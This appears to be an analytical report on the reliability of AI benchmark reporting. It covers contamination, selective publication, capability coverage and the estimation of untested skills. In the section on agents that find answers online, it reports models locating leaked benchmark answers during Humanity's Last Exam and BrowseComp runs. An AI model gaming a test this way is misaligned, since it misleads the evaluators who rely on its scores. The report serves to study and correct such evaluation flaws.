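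A single gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated. The evidence would be stronger if the developer's scores stayed higher on many benchmarks after an outsider had matched the prompt, harness, tasks, limits and grader. None of the comparisons above shows that pattern.

### How to look for train-test overlap

Only someone with the training data can measure train-test overlap directly, and for most leading models that means the developer. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 developers and found that nine disclosed enough for the public to assess overlap. Four had released their training data, so anyone could check it, and five had published overlap figures with their method. The 2025 transparency index gave none of 13 companies its point for disclosing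 overlap, but it requires figures for every evaluation, so the two counts don't show that disclosure got worse.

Anthropic gave no overlap figures for Opus 4.5, but it explained how it tried to remove test material from the training data. For question-and-answer tests, it removed any document that contained exact copies of at least five of a benchmark's question-answer pairs. This method finds a copy of a whole test but misses translations and, for example, a forum post that discusses two of the questions.

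For longer tasks, Anthropic split the benchmarks and the training documents into every possible run of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed documents with more than 40% overlap. Light editing defeats this method. If someone changes every 20th token in a 100-token question, each of its 81 runs contains a changed token, so the measured overlap is zero even though 95% of the text is the same. The method can also flag documents wrongly, for instance when a question quotes a well-known passage that appears on many websites without the answer.

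A canary string is a distinctive series of characters that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that developers can filter any document containing it out of their training data. Terminal-Bench has one. The filter misses any copy of a task that someone reposts without the string.

All three filters failed on AIME 2025. One problem asks for the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple, with the answer given as the sum of the fraction's numerator and denominator in lowest terms. Opus 4.5 made a small mistake and calculated 27,903/32,768, which would give 60,671. It then answered 237, which is correct (the true probability is 109/128) but did not follow from its working. Anthropic investigated and found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. It published the model's AIME score of 92.77% with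 a warning that contamination may have inflated it, and repeated the warning for Opus 4.6's 99.79%.

### Comparison with fresh questions

Outsiders without the training data can compare a model's scores on old and new questions. This is especially useful for coding benchmarks that draw tasks from public GitHub projects. VentureBeat explains that the problem, the discussion and often the exact solution to these tasks are already in the training data. SWE-rebench, a coding test, regularly collects new tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that Opus 4.6 came first on 57 tasks from February 2026 with 65.3%, about 15 points below its score on SWE-bench Verified.

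That drop doesn't measure memorization, because the new tasks may be harder and the setup differs. The gaps between models are also hard to interpret, since the margin of error for one run on 57 tasks is about ±12 points. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* notes that six leading models are within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but almost six points apart, or three to four tasks, on the fresh tasks, and suggests that this reveals how some of them got their scores.

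OpenAI also built a newer test, the set of 20 software flaws from June to August 2026, because it suspected that Astra's training data might include some of ExploitBench's flaws. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0% on the newer set. Its training data ends on April 30, 2026, so it can't have included public discussion of flaws that came to light later. Again, difficulty could explain much of the drop, because GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell steeply too.

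To help separate difficulty from memory, a tester could run an older model whose training data ends before either set of questions appeared. Any drop in its score from one set to the other would be due to difficulty, and an extra drop in the newer model's score would be evidence that its training data overlapped with the questions. This still wouldn't be conclusive, because an older model may be too weak to answer many questions in either set.

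A score can also be suspiciously high. In September 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, or 485 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500, such as hidden tests that required unstated details. Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it passed at least about 67 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the fixes, or it may have guessed details such as function names, as a good programmer can. An agent might also find the fix in the project's later history, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks internet access in its own runs.

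### The ARC-AGI-1 correction

Training on similar questions can raise a score even if the model has never seen the test. ARC Prize publishes two sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, one for training and one for testing, and withholds others. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles. On November 24, 2025, it corrected the card to say that it had combined the public training and test puzzles, reshuffled them, and trained on part of the mixture. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles, some of which the model had probably trained on.

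The new chart shows results on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, which few outsiders have seen and which Anthropic didn't train on. The headline score of 80.0% also comes from these puzzles, so the correction didn't change it. But Opus 4.5 was trained on a wider range of similar puzzles than Anthropic first said, so the score is good evidence that the model can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind but weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar kinds. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, for which Anthropic did no specific training. That benchmark is harder by design, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show how much the training helped.

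No rerun could have exposed this error. An outsider who tested Opus 4.5 on the semi-private puzzles would have got about the same 80%.

### Agents that find the answers online

A model with web access can find a benchmark's answers during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of websites for Opus 4.6, had another Claude model read every transcript for signs of copied answers, and had staff review the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong answers. A better detection program later found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

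The same program led to two corrections to Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores in March 2026. Its best score as a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and its score as a team of agents, in which one model hands out work to others, fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so each is worth 0.079 percentage points. Anthropic's corrections lowered the single agent's count of correct answers from 1,063 to 1,060 and the agent team's from 1,099 to 1,096. For the single agent, Anthropic found three answers that the model had reached by an unintended route and marked them wrong without a rerun. For the team, it found 11, blocked the pages with the leaked answers, and ran those questions again. The team got eight of them right the second time. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team's score would have been 85.94% instead of 86.57%.

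With 1,266 questions, a score needs two decimal places to show exactly how many the model got right in one run. The second decimal place doesn't help measure how good the model is, because the margin of error for new questions of the same kind is about ±2 points, eight times the size of the correction. If Anthropic had rounded to whole numbers, the scores would have been 84% and 87% both before and after the correction.

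The corrections are more informative about the checking, because Anthropic's original program missed these cases and its replacement may have missed others. Anthropic rechecked only the best of the single-agent results, so the rest of that chart may include a few more unintended solutions. Rivals' scores may need larger corrections or none, and Anthropic noted when it tightened its checks for the Opus 4.5 card that it couldn't vouch for other developers' methods. A company that looks harder for such cases than its rivals do lowers its own relative score, so a published correction isn't in itself a sign of unusually bad testing.

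### Results chosen from several

Even when the test questions are new to the model and each score is measured honestly, a developer can also inflate the published score by testing several versions and reporting the best, since the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers and found evidence of this. Some companies could privately test unreleased variants on the site and then choose which to release. Meta tested 27 before launching Llama 4.

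To test how much chance affects scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. The copies' scores differed by 17 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models had received a combined 29.7%. When they trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

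LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any provider could test models before release and that some had chosen to test more. It publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, not the highest score from private testing. It also objected to a simulation in which all variants were equally good and differed only by luck, comparing this to assuming that the best three-point shooter in basketball is no better than average. It added that the large training gain was measured on an automated test, not in votes from real users.

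LMArena is right that picking the best variant isn't cheating if the variant really is better. New votes after release should also remove most of the luck from private testing. But a company that picks from 27 variants by user votes will tend to release one that is good at winning those votes, and new votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena's safeguard also failed in the case that drew the most attention. The high Arena score Meta advertised for Llama 4 belonged to an experimental chat version, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but LMArena did not dispute that private testing took place.

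Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, which says it committed to its tests before it had any results, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro was within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond and ahead of it in competition math. But it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63% on ARC-AGI-2, and 44% to 60% on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

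CAISI reproduced both of the Z.ai results it checked for GLM-5.2, but its PortBench results cast doubt on Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 41.7% and Opus 4.8 at 60.7%. The margin of error on that 19-point gap is about ±12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap could mean that Z.ai reported tests that suited its model, that public tests had leaked into the training data, or that PortBench requires a skill the public tests don't. CAISI can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

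### Private test sets

PortBench is more convincing than a public test in one respect, because CAISI wrote the tasks and has never published them. Artificial Analysis similarly runs AutomationBench on 657 tasks that the public can't see, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Private tasks can still leak during testing. To test a closed model, testers have to send the tasks to a server that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the developer may be able to keep a copy. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded models on its own servers, which it couldn't do with Claude or GPT models.

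When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders also have to trust whoever holds them. FutureHouse could find wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because anyone can read that exam, but only CAISI can check PortBench for mistakes. CAISI is an American agency that compares Chinese models with American ones, so some readers will not want to rely on its word alone. Publishing a few retired tasks would let outsiders judge the benchmark's quality without revealing the rest.

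Published scores are even harder to trust when the developer paid for the test. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and keeps its problems private, but Vellum notes that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. He also said that Epoch should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

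OpenAI now cites FrontierMath Tier 4 near the top of its launch post for Astra, which scored 97.6%. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, and there is some evidence that a model can do well without access to the problems, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% in OpenAI's own table. The percentages are consistent with Astra solving 40 of 41 problems and Fable 5.1 solving 36, so OpenAI's access could account for a lead of at most four problems. Epoch could test this by publishing separate scores for the problems OpenAI has and the ones it has never seen. If Astra did equally well on both, the access would matter much less.

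## How much of a model's range do the published benchmarks cover?

OpenAI published forty rows of scores for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes about fifty benchmarks. These results alone don't show how much of each model's range the tests cover. Measuring that requires a capability taxonomy, a structured list of the capabilities a model is meant to have or be judged on. Coverage is the share of that list with a published result.

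The list of abilities used to measure coverage can change the result as much as the choice of tests, so a coverage figure is meaningful only for a fixed list. A developer that publishes one math score and one coding score covers 100% of a list of math and coding, but 50% of a list that adds translation and speech. Splitting speech into listening and speaking lowers coverage to 40%, although the developer's tests are the same.

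### Lists built from what developers train and test

The simplest list of capabilities to measure coverage against is the developer's own, which seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed. It might include code, long context and audio, and the developer also decides which benchmark belongs to which capability. Such a list is useful for checking whether a company tested what it worked on, but it leaves out any skill the company wasn't aiming for. A company could also raise its coverage just by shortening the list.

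Baack and colleagues started from the benchmarks instead, grouping them into 22 categories based on what their creators say they measure. A benchmark can belong to more than one category. Some categories are broad, such as coding, which covers writing, repairing and running code. Others are narrow, such as "instruction retention", which is whether a model still respects a user's constraints many turns later.

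These categories came from benchmarks that developers had highlighted, so the list leaves out any capability that nobody tests. The industry as a whole therefore has 100% coverage by construction. The list is still useful for comparing one developer with the rest, but it has no category for computer security, even though hacking tests now take up several rows of OpenAI's table.

### Lists built from human psychology

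A list of human abilities that doesn't depend on existing AI tests can help show what those tests miss. One such list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology, which groups abilities by which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and the best-known adaptation for AI drops six physical or sensory ones.

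That adaptation comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten domains worth 10 points each:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- math
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
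- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

The scoring tables split the broad abilities into 47 narrower ones. Retrieval, for example, includes both listing many uses for a pencil and not making up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks for the domains instead of assigning benchmarks. The tasks include recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation and repeating a rhythm, and they leave testers to use the best tests available at the time. This keeps the list from going out of date when a benchmark saturates, but it also means two testers can reach different scores for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good score on any one dataset as necessary but not sufficient.

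The list leaves out physical skills and specialist professional know-how, and its examples are all in English. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the list also excludes autonomous agency. Planning is included, but it is worth one point in 100. Leaving out agency is a serious omission for anyone applying the list to a 2026 release table, because so many of the tests there are agentic.

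Google DeepMind's framework, described in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also has ten parts, but different ones. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

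Burnell and colleagues want a set of tasks for each faculty that isolates it as far as possible, with private questions and an outside auditor. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests, so that a model's result could be given as a percentile. The proposal leaves out touch and smell, and it treats speed, creativity and a model's behavioral tendencies as separate matters. Burnell and colleagues also warn that their tests can't replace trying a system on the work it will do.

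The two lists give different weight to speed and to theory of mind, which is reasoning about what other people believe and want. The older list, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives speed 10 points in 100 and theory of mind two. The DeepMind list, by Burnell and colleagues, doesn't count speed as a faculty, and it makes theory of mind one of the three parts of social cognition, which is a faculty.

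A list of human abilities may not suit a machine. Burnell and colleagues concede that some parts of human cognition may not matter for AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser scans. The best argument for using psychology's categories is that researchers have tested them on people for about a century, while nobody has comparable evidence for a list made up for AI.

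In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten domains equally. A system that scored 90% on speed would add nine points to its AGI score even if it couldn't store any new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead in this way and recommend reporting all ten scores. The same objection applies to any coverage percentage, since it counts a minor category as much as a vital one.

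### Rating each question by what it demands

The lists so far lead people to put a whole benchmark under one or two headings. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels), in which every question is rated on 18 scales. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two are for how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

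Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". One of the researchers' examples is a classic puzzle in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for modeling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings correlated with ones that five people had agreed on, at an average of 0.86 across the scales. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that have no higher rating on another scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

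Coverage also depends on the range of difficulty in a benchmark's questions. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* gives the example of TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time that has only medium-difficulty questions, so it can't show where a weak model starts to fail or how far a strong one can go. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to test logical reasoning but also requires specialist knowledge, so a low score could mean a lack of either.

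Microsoft reports that the ratings also predicted, with about 88% accuracy, whether models such as GPT-4o would succeed on a given question. Zhou and colleagues found that the ratings did better than other methods on kinds of task the predictor hadn't seen, which are harder to predict. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The first version covers only text, so it has no scale for hearing. The scales also overlap, and two pairs have correlations above 0.8.

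### One benchmark in several categories

Most benchmarks require more than one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of understanding a film, which takes hearing, sight and working memory. In the taxonomy of Baack and colleagues, the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025 have 24 entries because some are listed under more than one category. Humanity's Last Exam is listed under math, "reasoning and knowledge", and audio-visual understanding.

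Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 benchmarks as math tests, including GPQA Diamond, which by their own breakdown is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. The label has some basis, since physics problems involve calculation, but it stretches the category a long way.

Counting one test toward several categories makes coverage look better than it is. If a developer publishes a single score for Humanity's Last Exam, three categories count as covered. But only about 14% of the questions require an image, so a model that got all of those wrong could still score about 86%, and readers couldn't tell from that score that it can't interpret images.

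A reasonable standard is that published results cover a category if readers could tell from them whether the model is bad at it. One weak test usually doesn't meet this standard, because it may have too few questions, a narrow range of difficulty or a format that lets models guess. If the only translation test is from English into French, for example, thousands of other language pairs are untested. Burnell and colleagues ask for several tasks in different formats for each faculty, partly because quirks in one task's format can raise or lower a score.

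### Studies that measured coverage

The most direct attempt to measure coverage, *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), used a list from the EU's Code of Practice. The list names capabilities and propensities, or behavioral tendencies, that matter for the severe risks the Code calls systemic. *Bench-2-CoP* counts 13 capabilities, including offensive hacking, knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, persuasion, long-term planning, using tools, processing several modalities, evading human oversight and doing AI research. The nine propensities include bias and a tendency to hallucinate. Regulators wrote the list with severe harm in mind, so it leaves out ordinary skills such as arithmetic, writing and translation.

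The researchers reviewed the benchmarks that five large developers use and picked five to analyze, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and BBQ, which tests social bias. They added Humanity's Last Exam as a newer example and left out coding and math tests, which they judged to have little to do with safety. Experts labeled 597 questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts more closely than two other models did, and the researchers used it to label all 194,955 questions.

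Coverage was very uneven. Gemini found no questions on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research. It found five on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 on offensive hacking. It counted about 105,000 as tests of hallucination. Such tests made up 61.6% of the relevant questions in the average benchmark.

Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks can't by themselves provide the evidence that the EU rules call for. That seems right for these six benchmarks, but several of the figures need care:

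- The best-covered capability, processing several modalities, has 9,502 questions, or 81% of all those on capabilities. Most of them are text questions that merely describe something visual, such as a diagram. Without them, the other 12 capabilities share about 2,200 questions, roughly 1% of the total.
- MMLU's test has 14,042 questions, but the study counts 115,700. The rest are probably practice questions distributed with the test, which don't enter a published score. They would make up about half of everything the study counted.
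- The hand-labeled sample was small. If the counts are right, it probably contained no questions on weapons or hacking, so it says little about how well Gemini recognizes the rarest kinds.
- Leaving out coding tests made low counts for hacking, tool use and AI research more likely from the start.

The study's results also depend heavily on how the researchers categorized the questions. When they grouped their categories into broad risks, 88.2% of the questions in the six benchmarks fell under "harmful manipulation". That group included every question on hallucination and bias, so a trivia question that a model might answer wrongly counted as a test of manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, were about whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

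Later work used wider sets of tests. The figures that Baack and colleagues give for each category imply that the 231 benchmarks of 2025 fill about 298 places, because some count in more than one category. Math has 51, audio-visual understanding 46, and reasoning and knowledge 45. Translation has five. Health, writing style, instruction retention, three-dimensional spatial understanding, and general alignment with users' preferences have only two each. Having many benchmarks in a category doesn't prove that they are good, but it is hard to cover a field like health with two.

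Most of the 20 benchmarks in the ADeLe battery required no modeling of other minds and no spatial reasoning. The researchers chose them for quality and diversity, largely from those presented at AI conferences in 2024, so the result is fair evidence about text benchmarks of that period. Burnell and colleagues likewise see large gaps in tests of social cognition, as well as in metacognition, attention and learning, though this is their expert judgment rather than a count. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the launch post for the framework, announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

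### A count for GPT-6 Astra

None of these studies covers the release documents of late 2026, so the rough count below uses 22 capability tests that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, nearly all of them in its launch post. It counts repeat scores on one benchmark as a single test. It leaves out the alignment rows, the indexes that combine other tests, and three life-science tests, which would probably only add to categories that already have results.

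Each test is assigned to one of the 22 categories of Baack and colleagues, except Humanity's Last Exam, which keeps its three categories. The coding category contains FrontierCode, DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OpenAI's database migration test. It also contains ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SRE-Bench, because no other category is a better fit for tests of hacking and program analysis. Strategic planning contains Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Science and the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. Tool use contains OSWorld and AutomationBench.

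| Kind of category | Several tests | One test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and general skills (15) | coding (7), reasoning and knowledge (2), math (2), long context (2) | factuality, health | commonsense, semantic search, general preferences, writing style, instruction following, instruction retention, base model capabilities, translation, multilingual performance |
| Multimodal (4) | pattern recognition (2) | audio-visual understanding, spatial understanding | generating images, audio or video |
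| Agentic (3) | strategic planning (3), tool use (2) | none | following rules while using tools |
| All 22 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

Half of the categories have at least one test, and about a third have several. Some of the untested categories don't matter much, such as semantic search, which is mainly a job for a different kind of model. One or two of the alignment rows might also count as tests of whether a model follows rules.

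Two of the four categories with a single test are only nominally covered. The test for factuality is OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, whose size is unknown. The test for audio-visual understanding is Humanity's Last Exam, in which only a small share of the questions include images.

The multimodal tests are narrower than they appear in the table. Apart from Humanity's Last Exam, they cover only sheet music, computer-aided design and finding things in screenshots (ScreenSpot-Pro). None of the 22 tests uses sound or video, and none is designed to measure performance in languages other than English. The forty rows of the launch table fall under ten subjects, none of which is audio, video or languages, so counting every row would probably leave the same gaps. OpenAI may still run such tests, since its 2025 system card for o3 included results in 13 languages.

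The same 22 tests give a different picture under the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Domain | Tests |
|---|---|
| Visual processing | ScreenSpot-Pro, string quartets, BenchCAD, Humanity's Last Exam |
| General knowledge | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Math | FrontierMath Tier 4, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Reading and writing | two long-document tests |
| On-the-spot reasoning | ARC-AGI-3 |
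| Long-term memory retrieval | OpenAI's hallucination benchmark |
| Working memory | none |
| Long-term memory storage | none |
| Auditory processing | none |
| Speed | none |

Coverage rises from 50% to 60%, and four of the ten domains have several tests. But 12 of the 22 tests now fall under no domain: HealthBench Professional and 11 tests of coding, hacking and other agentic work, where OpenAI put most of its effort. The agentic tests arguably measure planning and could count as on-the-spot reasoning, which would give that domain several tests but leave overall coverage at 60%.

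Coverage is lower when counted by the narrower abilities. The four domains without a test contain 22 of the 47 abilities, so coverage is at most 53%. The actual figure must be lower, because some abilities in the other six domains also lack a test. Visual processing, for example, has four tests, but none requires the model to generate a picture or a video, which is worth three of the domain's ten points.

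Most of the 22 tests would fall under problem solving on DeepMind's list, and none seems designed to isolate attention or social cognition. ExploitBench and ExploitGym would fall under offensive hacking on the EU list. Prandi and colleagues had found 31 questions on that capability among nearly 195,000, so OpenAI's published tests cover it much better than the older benchmarks did.

Both tables show that these tests don't measure how well Astra handles sound, but the tables differ on languages and memory. The first table has two empty categories because none of the tests are in languages other than English. The second doesn't show this gap because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their list around English. Only the second table has a domain for remembering things from one day to the next, and it is empty. A developer could honestly report either coverage figure, but a reader who saw only one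 table would miss a gap that the other shows.

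## What can be concluded when some capabilities are untested?

None of the 22 capability tests that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra uses sound. A reader could try to infer how well Astra understands speech from the other results. The reliability of that inference depends on why the speech result is missing and how closely skill with speech correlates with the skills OpenAI did test.

### Why a result is missing

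When a model's release documents give no result for a capability, readers usually can't tell whether the developer never tested for it or tested for it and kept the result private.

Developers often have test results that they don't publish. Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers about fifty, so Anthropic probably knows a good deal about its models that the card's readers don't.

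If a developer ran a test but didn't report the score, the omission is weak evidence that the score was low. Developers have a reason to leave out bad scores, but they may also leave out a score for innocent reasons, such as a faulty grader. If nobody ran the test, the missing score is evidence of little beyond the developer's priorities.

Earlier documents sometimes help readers guess whether a developer tested a capability without publishing the result. OpenAI reported multilingual results for o3, so it is more likely to have private multilingual results for Astra than private results for a skill it has never reported, but this doesn't prove that it has them. A developer could remove the doubt by listing every benchmark it ran, including those whose scores it withholds. The transparency index doesn't require such a list, and it gives its evaluation point even for incomplete results.

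### Bounds on the average

Suppose a model has ten capabilities of equal weight, each scored from 0 to 100. The developer has published scores for six, and they average 80. Those six contribute 480 points. The other four could contribute anything from 0 to 400, so the total is between 480 and 880 and the overall average is between 48 and 88.

If *c* is the coverage, written as a fraction, and *a* is the average of the published scores, the bounds are:

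*c* × *a* ≤ overall average ≤ *c* × *a* + 100 × (1 − *c*)

The bounds are 100 × (1 − *c*) points apart, or 40 points here, whatever the published scores are. Each newly covered capability narrows the gap by 10 points, but a second coding test doesn't narrow it because coding is already covered.

These bounds are too wide for many comparisons. A rival with results for all ten capabilities and an average of 70 could be anywhere from 22 points better than the first model to 18 points worse, even though the first model's reported average is 80. Assumptions can narrow the range. If none of the four missing scores is below 40 or above 90, the overall average lies between 64 and 84. But the reader then has to justify those limits with evidence other than the published scores.

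### Publishing the best six

Now suppose the developer has tested all ten capabilities and got these invented scores:

| Capability | Score | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 92 | yes |
| Math | 90 | yes |
| Science questions | 86 | yes |
| Long documents | 78 | yes |
| Desktop tasks | 70 | yes |
| Reading charts | 64 | yes |
| Health advice | 60 | no |
| Translation | 55 | no |
| Speech | 45 | no |
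| Video | 40 | no |

All ten scores average 68, but the six published ones average 80. Every published score is true, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from the selection. There are 210 ways to choose six capabilities out of ten, and the average score ranges from about 56 to 80 depending on the choice. If a developer chose the six at random, the expected average would be 68.

A reader who knew that these were the best six scores could draw a stronger conclusion. No missing score could be above 64, so the overall average would be at most 73.6 rather than 88. In practice, readers don't know how a developer chose which scores to include.

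Companies tend to train hardest on the skills they plan to sell, and then they test those skills. The published average would therefore be too high as an estimate for the whole list of capabilities, even if the developer had never tested speech and so had no speech score to hide.

### Predicting the missing scores

The main objection to the bounds argument is that it leaves out what people know about models. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, so a few of them should predict the rest. For example, a model that does very well on six varied tests is unlikely to score zero on the next four.

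The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts this idea into practice. It gives each model one number for general capability, even when the models took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises as capability passes that point. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

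Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark separates models of similar ability well, but only within a narrow range of ability.

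A program searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that together best reproduce all the known scores. The benchmarks are connected through the models tested on them. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links the two models, and also links benchmarks 1 and 3.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Missing scores have no effect on the estimates, because the fit leaves them out instead of filling them in with zeros or averages. To avoid estimates based on too little data, Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model.

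### A worked estimate

Turning the formula around gives a model's capability from its score *s*:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*

For example, a model might score 72% on ARC-AGI and have no WeirdML score. (Epoch requires more than one score, but using one keeps the arithmetic short.) The logarithm of 0.72/0.28 is 0.944. Dividing by 0.21 gives 4.5, so the model's capability is about 149.9. Putting 149.9 into the formula for WeirdML gives a predicted score of about 59%.

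That prediction is rough, because Epoch's fit allows real scores to scatter around the expected ones. Epoch estimates the amount of scatter for each benchmark, starting from an assumed standard deviation of around 10 percentage points where the expected score is 50%. With that much scatter, a prediction of 59% is compatible with real scores from about 40% to 78%.

Suppose the developer had run WeirdML, got 40%, and kept the result private. A least-squares fit to both scores, with the benchmark values held fixed, would put the model at about 148.5, so hiding the bad result raises the index by only a point or two. But a reader who trusts the prediction would expect 59% on WeirdML instead of 40%. The overall index can therefore be nearly right even when the estimate for an unreported skill is badly wrong.

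### The assumption about missing scores

The method assumes that, among equally capable models, whether a score is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Epoch says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it tests leading models first, so smaller models have patchier results. These gaps fit the assumption and do little harm, because the missing scores wouldn't be especially low for models of that ability. The assumption fails when a developer omits tests on which its model did worse than expected.

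Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick the scores they publish. To guard against this, it runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad results alike. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* currently lists 59 benchmarks, and developers supply the scores for only 14 of them, mostly older tests such as MMLU, so selective publishing by developers probably has little effect on the index. However, Epoch keeps each model's highest score across effort settings, so a model tested at many settings has more chances to get a high score by luck.

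None of this helps with a skill that no benchmark in the index measures, because the formula requires a difficulty and a slope, and neither is available for that skill.

### How well the prediction works

There is decent evidence for the reply. Ho and colleagues compared the scores predicted by their fit with the actual scores. The fit explained 71% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. They had already used most of these scores to make the fit, so this was an easier test than predicting hidden scores. Even at 71%, the errors are sizable. If models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is about 11 points.

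In a harder test, Ho and colleagues predicted a measure from outside the data, METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark. So a composite of many tests predicted a new measure better than most single tests did, but time horizons come largely from software work, which is close to what many of the benchmarks test. Epoch has since added time horizons to the index, so they can no longer serve as an outside check.

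Predictions are probably worst for the newest benchmarks. When few models do well on a test, the data are little help in predicting where its scores will start to climb, and Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### One factor, two or three

If one underlying ability explains benchmark scores, the scores on almost any handful of good tests will predict the scores on the others. If three abilities explain them, a reader needs at least one test of each to make that prediction. Researchers look for these abilities with factor analysis, which finds the smallest number of hidden quantities that can account for how scores vary together.

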